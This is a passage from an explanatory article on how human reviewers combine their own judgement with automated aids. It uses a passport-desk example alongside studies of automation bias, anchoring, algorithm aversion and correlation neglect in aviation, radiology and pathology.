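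Whether it is worse to rely on the software too much or too little depends on whether the software or the officer is more accurate. In this example the software is more accurate, so relying on it too much does little harm. However far the officer overshoots the ideal shift, in the model her accuracy never falls below the software's 93.3%. Relying on it too little can lower her accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and the desk does better than the software alone only if she makes slightly more than half of the ideal shift. With poor software, relying on it too much is the worse mistake. If the software's d′ were 1, the ideal shift would be 0.40 and the best possible accuracy 86.0%. An officer who still shifted by 1.32, as she should with the good software, would be right in 80.0% of cases, compared with 84.1% on her own.

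In the model, the size of the shift also determines the two unknowns in the earlier formula for review, the shares of correct and of wrong machine answers that a reviewer adopts after disagreeing. An officer who makes half the ideal shift adopts 69% of the correct answers and 25% of the wrong ones, while one who makes the full ideal shift adopts 94% and 55%. She can't raise one share without raising the other, because a flag on an honest traveller looks the same to her as a flag on an impostor. To do better, she would need better evidence of her own or more information from the software than a flag.

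An audit that counts only the software errors a reviewer fails to correct can therefore rank reviewers in the wrong order. The ideal officer corrects only 25 of the software's 67 errors, while an officer who ignores the software altogether gets 56 of those cases right. The audit would rank the second officer first, although she makes about three times as many mistakes overall.

### The loss from a yes-or-no output

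Even with a perfect shift, the officer's 94.9% is below the 96.4% that best-weighting fusion reaches with the same two judges. The 1.5-point difference arises entirely because the software gives her only a flag, not its score. Travellers scored at 51 and 99 both get a flag, and she can't tell that the second flag deserves far more weight. Training her can't recover this loss, but showing her the score could, because an officer who adjusted her criterion correctly to every possible score would match the best fusion exactly.

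An officer who makes only half of the ideal shift loses a further 1.9 points, from 94.9% to 93.0%. A different display, practice or feedback might help her make the full shift, but a finer score from the software won't help if she doesn't use it.

Reducing the officer's score to a yes-or-no label, as the confusion-matrix method does, loses only 0.8 points, about half as much as reducing the software's score, because the officer's score holds less information. Machine-first review with a plain flag therefore discards the finer detail in the score of the stronger judge, the software, while keeping that of the weaker one, the officer.

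For designers who want a quick estimate, Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best d′ that a person can reach with a yes-or-no aid across many combinations of ability, and then looked for a simple expression that fits the results:

Best aided d′ ≈ √(dH² + dA² − 0.3·dH·dA)

The approximate formula resembles the best-weighting formula with a deduction for the lost detail, and it accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the calculated values. For the officer and the software it gives 3.35, slightly above the exact 3.27. In the same calculations, a badly matched partner adds little. A person with a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 with an equally good aid, but only 1.08 with an aid half as good. With an aid twice as good, the team reaches 2.06, compared with 2 for the aid alone.

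All these figures are ceilings, because they assume a reviewer who weighs the machine's answer perfectly and whose errors are unrelated to the machine's.

### What people did with an aid that was right 93% of the time

If people make the wrong shift, the contingent criterion model can describe their decisions afterwards but can't predict them, because nothing in it determines how wrong the shift will be. Bartlett and McCarley raise this problem and deal with it by comparing people with rules that leave nothing to be fitted. Four of the rules suit yes-or-no answers:

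- *Best decides.* Whoever has the higher d′, person or machine, makes every decision.
- *Either says yes.* The answer is yes unless both say no, as Pollack and Madans proposed.
- *Coin flip.* When the two disagree, chance picks the answer.
- *Probability matching.* The person defers to the machine as often as the machine is right, so 93% of the time for a machine that is right 93% of the time.

They added the contingent criterion model with a perfect shift, and best weighting and equal weighting of graded scores, which makes seven.

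The participants were students and other young adults at an Australian university, 40 in the first experiment, 37 in the second and 36 in the third. They imagined being geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral into an orange strain and a blue one. Each sample was a square of random orange and blue dots, on average 52% in one colour and 48% in the other. An automated aid with a d′ of 3 displayed its classification for one second before the sample appeared. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it. After practice, they judged 100 samples alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

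In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. The third experiment added a reward of five points for each right answer and a penalty of five for each wrong one.

Working alone, the participants had hit rates of 82% or 83% and false alarm rates of 13% or 14%, which correspond to a d′ of about 2. They and the aid therefore closely matched the officer and the software in the running example, so their results can be compared with the example's numbers. In the last column of the table, a positive figure means that people did worse than the rule predicts.

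| Rule | d′ in the running example | Accuracy in the running example | Predicted minus observed d′, all three experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weighting of graded scores | 3.61 | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting of graded scores | 3.54 | 96.1% | 0.92 |
| Contingent criterion, perfect shift | 3.27 | 94.9% | 0.69 |
| Either says yes | 3.09 | 88.7% | 0.46 |
| Best decides | 3.00 | 93.3% | 0.29 |
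| Probability matching | 2.91 | 92.7% | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | 88.7% | −0.27 |

(The last column uses each participant's own unaided d′, so subtracting it from the second column gives only a rough idea of what people achieved. "Either says yes" has a high d′ but poor accuracy because it catches nearly every impostor at the price of stopping 21% of honest travellers.)

The aid raised d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments, and by 0.54 in the pooled data. But people using it were right only about 90% of the time, when they could have been right 93% of the time by copying it without looking at the dots. They got feedback on every picture, so they had seen how often the aid was right.

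People who saw the strength numbers gained slightly less from the aid than people who saw only a colour, but the difference was well within chance. Even a crude rule would have let them benefit from the numbers, such as following the aid when the number was high and their own judgement when it was low. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants avoided the effort of reading and remembering the number. So showing the software's score may not recover the 1.5 points that a yes-or-no output loses in theory.

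*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) tested whether a bare number is a poor format, in three more experiments on the same task. The aid expressed its judgement as a raw signal level, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio, a verbal description, or a verbal description with a spatial one. People again used the aid inefficiently in every format. Wickens and Colcombe likewise found no overall benefit when they added a middle "maybe" level to a cockpit alert. The evidence is mixed, though, because Bartlett and McCarley list several older studies in which people did better with graded warnings than with plain ones.

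*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people working with an aid of this quality were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together, so having to combine two opinions does not alone explain the inefficiency either.

Probability matching came closest to the sensitivity that people achieved, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use it as a rough forecast of aided performance. The forecast requires only the person's unaided accuracy and the aid's accuracy. But probability matching describes the participants' behaviour poorly. Someone who defers to the aid 93% of the time should show a very strong bias towards its verdict. The participants' bias was much weaker, and none of the seven rules predicted its size. They overrode the aid far more often than a probability matcher would, yet reached a similar d′. The match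 might not hold if the task or the aid's reliability changed.

### Does a moving criterion prove the model?

The participants did lean towards the aid's answer, as in earlier studies. Researchers had taken such shifts as evidence for the contingent criterion model, with people shifting their criterion too little. Bartlett and McCarley object that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who agrees with the machine some of the time out of habit will answer yes more often when the machine's answer is yes, even if her criterion never moves.

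For example, an officer might flip a coin whenever she disagrees with the software, without ever changing how much evidence she requires. Among the travellers the software flags, she would stop 92% of the impostors and 58% of the honest ones, and the standard formulas give a criterion of −0.81 for those rates. A researcher who saw only her answers could conclude that she had shifted her criterion about 60% as far as the ideal.

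The coin-flipper differs from an officer who really moves her criterion in apparent d′. Among flagged travellers, the coin-flipper's falls to 1.21 because surrendering at random wastes some of her evidence, while the contingent criterion model keeps it at 2. This difference is hard to measure, since an aid that is right 93% of the time is wrong in only about seven of 100 decisions.

Bartlett and McCarley therefore fitted competing models to all the answers at once. One was the contingent criterion model with the shift left free. Another assumed that each person settles disagreements by deferring with a fixed probability, regardless of her own confidence. They compared the models on a score that rewards good fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and a difference of three to seven points counts as considerable evidence for the lower-scoring model. The contingent criterion model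 scored 2375 and the deference model 2374, a difference too small to favour either. The "best decides" (2652) and "either says yes" (4120) models scored much worse.

They still preferred the contingent criterion model because they found it more plausible. The deference model fit the data only if people's rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always, which would mean that participants had no shared tendency. The contingent criterion model fit the data with a shared tendency. On average, participants moved their criterion by 0.54 after a yes and by 0.60 after a no, about half the ideal shift of 1.19 in each direction. This agrees with a much older finding, which psychologists call "sluggish beta", that people adjust their criteria too little when events become rarer or errors have worse consequences.

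A shift of that size would give an accuracy of about 92% at the passport desk, somewhat better than the participants' 90%. Differences between participants could explain some of the gap, because people who shift far too little lose more accuracy than average shifters gain. Something besides a small shift could also have been going wrong.

The two accounts differ in how an officer's confidence affects her overrides. If she moves her criterion, she overrides the software mainly when the faces look very different or very alike to her, whereas if she defers at random, she overrides it just as often when she is unsure. Varying the difficulty of the task therefore helps to distinguish the accounts. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) did this in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. In two experiments, participants saw numerical readings and decided whether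 each came from a signal or from noise. The two kinds of reading were further apart for some groups than for others. The researchers fitted the contingent criterion model and a model in which people simply defer to the aid on some trials, but the best fit came from a mixture in which a person picks one of these strategies at random on each trial.

If the mixture model is right, an officer weighs the flag against what she sees in some cases and simply accepts it in others. She can then under-rely and over-rely on flags in the same shift, giving them too little weight in the cases she thinks about and too much in those she doesn't. Averaging how far the flags move her judgement across all cases would hide both errors. Telling her to trust the software more might improve her considered decisions while doing nothing for the cases where she already accepts its answer without thinking.

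### Better machines and larger losses

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* reports an experiment in which people worked with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved their performance and the 60% aid did not. However, people came close to the best performance possible with the 60% aid, and fell far short of the best possible with the 96% aid.

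The contingent criterion model explains most of this. People look efficient with a bad aid because the ideal response is to almost ignore it. For an officer with a d′ of 2, the ideal shift in criterion is 0.20 with the 60% aid, 0.87 with the 85% aid and 1.59 with the 96% aid. If she ignored the aid, her accuracy would be 84.1%. Perfect use of the worst aid would raise it to 84.6%, a gain of half a percentage point, while perfect use of the best would raise it to 96.6%, a gain of 12.5 points.

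*Leaving money on the table* (2025) extended the result to the difficulty of the person's own task. Its 127 participants worked with and without an aid, and the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between groups. Performance with the aid was always below the ideal, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Both findings fit the formula for the criterion, in which a more reliable aid makes ln(β) larger and a harder task makes d′ smaller. Either change means that people should shift their criterion further, but they don't increase the shift enough.

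People can trust an aid too much as well as too little. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which participants used a warning light to help them decide whether to run a simulated production process. People gave more weight to more accurate lights, but less than they should have. When the light was unrelated to the state of the process, they kept responding to it and did worse than they would have without it. In an older experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe, people had to spot a longer line among 16 and benefited from a cue only if it showed which group of lines to search. A cue that indicated only that a long line might be present changed their decision criteria but did not improve their results.

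These experiments suggest that people respond to a machine's quality, but over too narrow a range. They give a useless machine some weight and an excellent one too little. Almost all the evidence comes from volunteers doing artificial tasks for about an hour, with common positives and often immediate feedback, whereas border officers see few positives and seldom get immediate feedback. Even so, the evidence gives an agency a reason not to assume that the percentage of the ideal shift officers make with one system will hold for the next. Officers who make 80% of the ideal shift with today's software may make only 50% of it with a more accurate version, even if they behave as before, because the ideal shift is larger when the machine is more accurate.

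## What does seeing the machine's answer do to a reviewer's judgement?

In the contingent criterion model, a flag changes only how much evidence the officer requires before stopping a traveller. Real reviewers may also look at the faces less carefully, look for different things, or keep a doubt to themselves. Researchers often call all these effects "over-reliance", but each changes a different quantity.

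| Effect | Example at the passport desk | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The officer would have scored the faces at 30, but she starts from the software's 80 and adjusts only as far as 60 | The weight she gives the software, and so her criterion |
| Complacency | The software is usually right, so she only glances at the faces | How much evidence she gathers |
| Selective search | After a flag, she looks for differences between the faces and passes over similarities | Which evidence she gathers |
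| Reluctance to disagree | She thinks the faces match, but lets the flag stand because an override requires a written reason | Her willingness to disagree |

Automation bias can involve any of these, because researchers usually identify it by the errors that result. In an *omission error*, the officer misses an impostor because the software didn't flag him. In a *commission error*, she stops an honest traveller because the software flagged him, either without checking or despite what she could see. Researchers can't tell from a count of these errors what caused them.

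Predicted accuracy depends on whether the cause is anchoring or complacency. Anchoring leaves the officer's d′ at 2, so the formulas for a shifted criterion still apply, but complacency lowers d′. If only glancing at the faces cuts it to 1, even an officer who weighs each flag perfectly is right in 93.3% of cases, the same as the software alone.

### Anchoring on a number

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring in 1974, when they showed that even an irrelevant number pulls people's later estimates towards it. One explanation is that people start from the number, adjust until they reach a plausible answer and then stop, because adjusting takes effort. Researchers measure the pull with the *weight of advice*:

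Weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (advice − own first estimate)

An officer who would have said 30, sees 80 and settles on 60 has given the software a weight of 0.6.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring and automation bias in the same readings. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The average error fell from about 14 percentage points without the AI to 12 with it.

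To measure anchoring, the researchers calculated how strongly each expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate predicted the expert's final one. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, which they call moderate anchoring. The AI's weight is not obviously too high, because the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 readings and further away in 234, so giving it roughly half the weight was reasonable.

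The figure may also overstate the AI's influence, because no group judged the images a second time without the AI. An expert's second estimate would differ somewhat from her first even without it. Even if she never saw the AI's estimate, it would help predict her second one, because both are estimates of the same true percentage. If her errors on the two occasions were unrelated and the AI were as accurate as she is, the calculation would give equal weight to her first estimate and the AI's, even though the AI had not influenced her.

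To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells required for one kind of DNA analysis. In 38 of the 560 aided readings (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. In 29 readings, a correct AI estimate led an expert to switch to the correct side.

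The two measures can give different results. An expert who moves from 60% to 50% because the AI's estimate is 40% shows anchoring but stays above the 25% line, while one who moves only from 26% to 24% crosses it. The 7% therefore depends partly on how many images were close to 25%. With no unaided second reading for comparison, it also includes some experts who would have changed sides anyway.

### Anchoring on a yes or no

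When the machine returns only a yes or no, there is no number to adjust from. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, therefore define anchoring as giving the machine's answer too much weight in Bayes' theorem. In terms of the passport desk:

Odds of an impostor = (evidence from the faces)^α × (evidence from the flag)^β × (odds beforehand)^γ

An ideal reviewer has all three exponents at 1, and an anchored one has a β above 1. The software's flag multiplies the odds of an impostor by 14. An officer with a β of 2 responds as if the flag multiplied the odds by 14 × 14, or about 195, which doubles the shift in her criterion. The participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments made about half the ideal shift, so their β was roughly 0.5, which is the opposite of anchoring by this definition.

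Rastogi and colleagues tested whether extra time reduces anchoring. They had 47 online workers predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. An AI was right 85% of the time in 15 practice cases but only 58.3% of the time in the 36 test cases, partly because the researchers had reversed its correct answers in eight cases where participants knew enough to notice. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed answers when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds.

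The researchers conclude that time weakens anchoring. But extra time also lets people take in more of the ten facts, which would probably have improved their predictions even without an AI. The experiment had no unaided group, so the improvement may reflect better evidence rather than a smaller β.

Their second experiment, with 479 people, did include an unaided group. The AI had only seven of the ten facts, so participants had information that it lacked. People alone were right 61.9% of the time and the AI 60%. The four groups who worked with the AI scored between 61.0% and 61.9%, no better than people alone. They did better than people alone when the AI was right, but this only made up for doing worse when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people alone got 61.8% of cases right, compared with 36% to 44% for those who saw its answer. One aided group had the same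 25 seconds for these cases as the unaided group and still scored 37.5%, so time doesn't explain the difference.

However, these participants had learned in practice that the AI was right 85% of the time. Under the contingent criterion model, someone who believes that figure and is right 62% of the time without the AI should accept about 99% of its answers. Even where the AI was confident, three of the aided groups accepted only 84% to 88%. The AI's answers did lower their accuracy on the cases it got wrong, but much of what looks like anchoring was a sensible response to the 85% figure, which was false.

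### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the map and gauges were always accurate.

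The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, even though the map or gauges showed that they were wrong, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said that the difference between the two groups should cause alarm about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall than those without it, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. Compared with the unaided students, they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong. Copying the aid every time would have given 88 correct responses, so their own checking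 added only 0.67.

Complacency is the simplest explanation for the omission errors. Students who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. Checking less can be sensible if it frees attention for something else, but these students followed the target no more accurately than the unaided group and found the task just as difficult.

The students may have made commission errors because they did not look at the gauges, or because they looked but trusted the aid more. Skitka investigated this with written scenarios that gave participants the information directly. In one, 70 students imagined they were pilots whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. They made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges. On average, they had no preference for the computer and followed whichever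 source was more reliable. This suggests that the students in the simulator had not looked at the gauges, but the evidence is indirect because the scenarios also removed the joystick and the time pressure.

People showed a different bias in two further scenarios. When only one source called for action, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor, they tended to follow that source, whether it was the computer or the gauges. A flag at a passport desk also calls for action, so some of an officer's compliance with flags may come from a preference for acting. She might comply as readily with a note from a colleague.

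In another simulator experiment with 144 students, errors didn't fall significantly when the researchers added a second crew member, put the word "Verify" on every instruction from the aid, or told students to verify each instruction. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce omissions. So the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires may help reviewers reject false flags without helping them catch impostors the software fails to flag.

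Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, so the link may exist only because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

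### Where reviewers look

Eye-tracking can show whether a machine's answer changes the evidence people gather. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with it. Among cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. On these cases, the number of points their eyes settled on per second fell by only about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44, so less looking may explain a small part of the drop in detection.

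When the AI had wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, the readers cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% before. If they had followed the marks blindly, they would have cleared fewer. A low suspicion score beside a mark may have reassured them. They may also have become less willing to recall women in general by the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms.

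Directing a reader's attention can also help. In a study by Gommers and colleagues, twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that they were more accurate with AI and spent more time on regions that contained real lesions. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* reports that they also looked at less of the breast overall. This is worthwhile when the AI has marked the right place, but a reader who looks at less of the image is less likely to find a cancer elsewhere.

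A reader who looks longer at a marked region may be trying to confirm the mark or to rule it out, and eye movements alone can't show which. In Mosier and colleagues' study, pilots explaining their decisions "remembered" expected cues that had never been there, which hints at a tendency towards confirmation.

If an officer does search for confirmation, her evidence stops being independent of the software's answer. After a flag, she looks for differences between the faces and finds some, because no two photographs match exactly. She then counts these differences as additional evidence, as though she would have noticed them without the flag. In Rastogi and colleagues' formula, she can have a β of exactly 1 and still reach the wrong odds, because the flag has already influenced the evidence from the faces.

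### Telling bias from reasonable trust

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
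|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are large, but a gap alone doesn't prove bias. The ideal officer in the running example is right in 99.0% of the cases the software gets right and 37.5% of those it gets wrong, a gap of about 61 points. She has no bias, but she can't tell the software's wrong answers from its right ones.

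The size of a justified gap depends on the machine's accuracy. If the software were right only 70% of the time, as the suggestions were for the last 40 mammograms, the ideal officer would be right in 92% of the cases the software got right and 72% of those it got wrong. The radiologists' gaps of 37 to 60 points look excessive next to that 20-point gap. But they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and had no reason to expect a 30% error rate. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the study measured responses to a simulated system, so the study's figures don't transfer directly to clinics.

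Comparing cases where the machine was right with cases where it was wrong therefore can't separate bias from reasonable trust. Two other comparisons are needed. One compares the same people's answers on the same cases with and without the machine, to show how much its answer changed theirs. The other compares their accuracy with the machine's help to the best they could have achieved, given their own ability and what they had been able to learn about the machine. Their trust is reasonable if it brings them close to that best, even if they become less accurate on the cases the machine gets wrong. It is excessive if trusting the machine less would have raised their accuracy over a realistic mix of cases.

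*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine doctors who read 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI made false findings on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable when they read without AI, but only 23.3% when they read with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and the figure for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings.

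Taib and colleagues also compared aided and unaided readings, but the readers' drop from 71% to 39% could result from sensible trust in a good system. When the ideal officer starts using the software, her hit rate on the impostors it misses falls from 84.1% to 37.5%. Her fall is steeper than the readers', yet she makes a large gain in overall accuracy.

The AI did badly in this test, though, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes. It marked 65% of the cancers and 70% of the healthy cases, so a mark gave no useful information about whether a woman had cancer. Readers who trusted the AI as much as it might deserve in a clinic were bound to do badly. A test set like this can show that an effect exists, but it overstates how often the effect would do harm in practice.

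### People who reject correct answers

Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people move only about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, although 50% would generally be rational if the advice is well-intentioned and independent. People give algorithms somewhat more weight, on average 45% in one set of experiments and 54% among family doctors assessing cancer risk. Even these weights are too low when the algorithm is much more accurate than the person. For the officer and the software, the best weight on the software would be 69% if both used the same scale and made independent errors. An officer who had scored a traveller at 30 should then move to 65 on seeing the software's 80, and moving only halfway, to 55, would be under-reacting.

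The pathology experts were also reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was correct. Radiology societies list this problem, *algorithmic aversion*, alongside its opposite, automation bias, in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

Both tendencies appeared in one experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, supposedly from an AI, which participants had to accept or reject. The researchers scored the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

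People caught 82% of the errors that looked like a misspelt number, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. In one table, 79% of participants rejected a correct figure that took specialist knowledge to verify. Participants accepted figures that looked right and rejected figures that looked wrong, so their mistakes reflected gaps in their knowledge rather than a general tendency to trust or distrust the AI.

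Participants who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier rejected more figures and were more accurate. But this result depends on how often the AI was wrong. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting them all would score 57% and accepting them all would score 43%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could have lowered accuracy.

### When people accept too much or too little

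*The order of judgement* probably matters. The students in Skitka's simulator could receive an instruction before they had looked at the gauges, and then they had no view of their own to defend. In most advice-taking experiments, people commit to an answer first and then give the advice too little weight. The two kinds of experiment also differ in many other ways, so only a test that varies the order alone can show how much effect it has.

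What people believe about the machine can matter more than how good it is, as Rastogi and colleagues' experiments with the false 85% figure show. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites several studies in which over-reliance on detection software depended on what people had heard about it. First-hand experience is a less dependable guide. Skitka's students thought their aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and many still followed its mistakes.

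Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. In their own experiment, it made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Their participants had to spot the early errors for themselves, and some may never have noticed them.

*Confidence and experience* usually reduce reliance. In the pathology study, experts gave the AI less weight if they had more years in the field or had been more confident in their first estimate. Those who were more confident in their final answer had relied on the AI more, but this may only be because agreeing with it reassured them. Experience doesn't always protect people from bad advice. The very experienced radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.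 AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which senior radiologists made biased decisions in about one in six manipulated cases, even when they could see an explanation of the AI's output. Experience can also lead people to reject good advice.

*Workload* makes people rely more on the machine, though not in every study. In the pathology study, the weight experts gave to the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the ten-second countdown. Harmful switches occurred in 19 out of 280 readings both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points under time pressure. Some extra reliance is reasonable when experts have to hurry, since their unaided estimates also got worse. The machine can also add to the workload. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, readers took 25 seconds over cases with no AI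 marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

Separately, reviewers disagree with the machine less often when disagreeing takes more work. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also spoiled fewer correct answers, and overall accuracy barely changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. The few seconds of extra typing produced the pattern of a higher criterion for disagreeing. Requiring officers to justify every override in writing may therefore make them override less without making them any better at telling which flags are wrong.

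## Why can an informative machine make a reviewer less accurate?

An officer can study every face carefully, know exactly how accurate the software is, and still do worse with its score than without it. Suppose she notices that the ears don't match, and the software's score already reflects that mismatch. If she treats the score as independent evidence, she counts the ears twice, an error called correlation neglect.

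### Counting a clue twice

This example uses a better officer and a worse program than the running example. The officer adds up ten clues, such as ear shape and the distance between the eyes. Each clue alone has a d′ of 1, and the clues' errors are independent. Adding ten clues multiplies the gap between impostors and honest travellers by 10 but the spread only by √10, so her d′ is √10, or about 3.16. The program adds up four clues, three of which are among her ten, and shows her the total. Its d′ is 2.

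| What the officer does with the program's total | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | √10 = 3.16 | 94.3% |
| Works out the one new clue and counts all 11 clues once | √11 = 3.32 | 95.1% |
| Gives it the best single weight, 0.36 | 3.21 | 94.6% |
| Adds it to her own total | 14/√20 = 3.13 | 94.1% |

Adding the totals would be correct if the two sets of clues were separate, but they share three clues, which get counted twice. The other eight count once, so the gap is 8 + 3 × 2 = 14. Doubling a clue quadruples its variance, so the spread is √(8 + 3 × 4) = √20. She gains one new clue from the program, but the extra noise from the three doubled clues outweighs it.

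The loss is only about 0.2 percentage points. In this model, double counting alone can lower an officer's d′ by at most 6%, which happens when the program has a third as many clues as she has and she already has all of them. The accuracy of the officer in the running example would then fall from 84.1% to 82.7%. A larger drop below her unaided accuracy must have some other cause, such as trusting the software too much or only glancing at the faces.

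### Evidence that people do it

In the best-known experiment on correlation neglect, reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked students in Bonn to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. The experiment did not test machines' advice on real cases. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. In one task these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and one group of students saw all four. The other group saw the 12, then the average of 12 with each of the other estimates: 10.5, 11 and 6. The students could work out the original numbers from these averages, so both groups had the same information, and the best answer for both was 7.75, the average of the four original estimates. The plain average of the second set is 9.88, because it counts the 12 several times. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

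The median student who saw the averages scored 0.68 on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. Most students scored close to 0 or 1. Tripling the payment made them spend longer on the task but did not make them allow more for the overlap.

The neglect disappeared when there were only two computers and two messages, which is closer to the position of an officer with one program. But one of those messages was already the right answer, so students didn't have to calculate anything. When Enke and Zimmermann kept the arithmetic the same but added more messages, the neglect returned. They conclude that people mostly fail to notice the overlap or think it through, since most can do the sums.

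### The value of the machine's information and the penalty for misusing it

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate what a machine could contribute from what a person loses by using it badly:

Improvement with the machine = value of what it adds to the person's knowledge − penalty for misusing it

The value is how much the machine's output would improve the answers of a perfect reasoner who knows what the person knows. The penalty measures how far the person's answers are from that reasoner's. The equation is exact for a family of error measures that includes squared error, if the person makes the best use of her own knowledge when she works alone.

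Suppose that in the worked case the officer is estimating how different two faces are, and each clue is a noisy measurement of that difference. Using the program's total perfectly would reduce her average squared error by about 3%. Adding the totals instead of weighting them properly increases the error by about 5%, so it ends up about 2% larger than without the program. A perfect reasoner can't become less accurate in this way, because she can always ignore a worthless score.

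Both terms depend on the *overlap coefficient*, written λ ("lambda"), which is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has:

λ = clues that both have / clues that the machine has

In the worked case, λ is 3/4. It differs from the error correlation, which is 0.47 for the same officer and program, because the error correlation also depends on how many clues the officer has.

Amin and colleagues then work out whether the person alone, the person with the machine, or the machine alone does best at each level of overlap. Their reviewer knows how accurate she and the machine are, but treats the two as independent. The table shows what their formulas give for an officer with ten clues, at the three overlaps they use as illustrations. These results assume that what everyone knows before looking, such as how different two faces usually are, is worth another ten clues.

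| Overlap | Officer alone is best | Officer with the machine is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | Machine has up to 15 clues | Machine has 16 or more |
| Medium (67%) | Machine has up to 6 clues | Machine has 7 to 11 | Machine has 12 or more |
| High (85%) | Machine has up to 9 clues | Never | Machine has 11 or more |

When the overlap is below 50%, most of the machine's clues are new to the reviewer, so it improves her accuracy even if she double-counts the shared ones. Above 50%, a weak machine makes her less accurate because it adds too few new clues to make up for the repeated ones. A stronger machine with the same overlap adds enough new clues to help. In every row, a machine that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with this reviewer, because she keeps giving her own clues too much weight.

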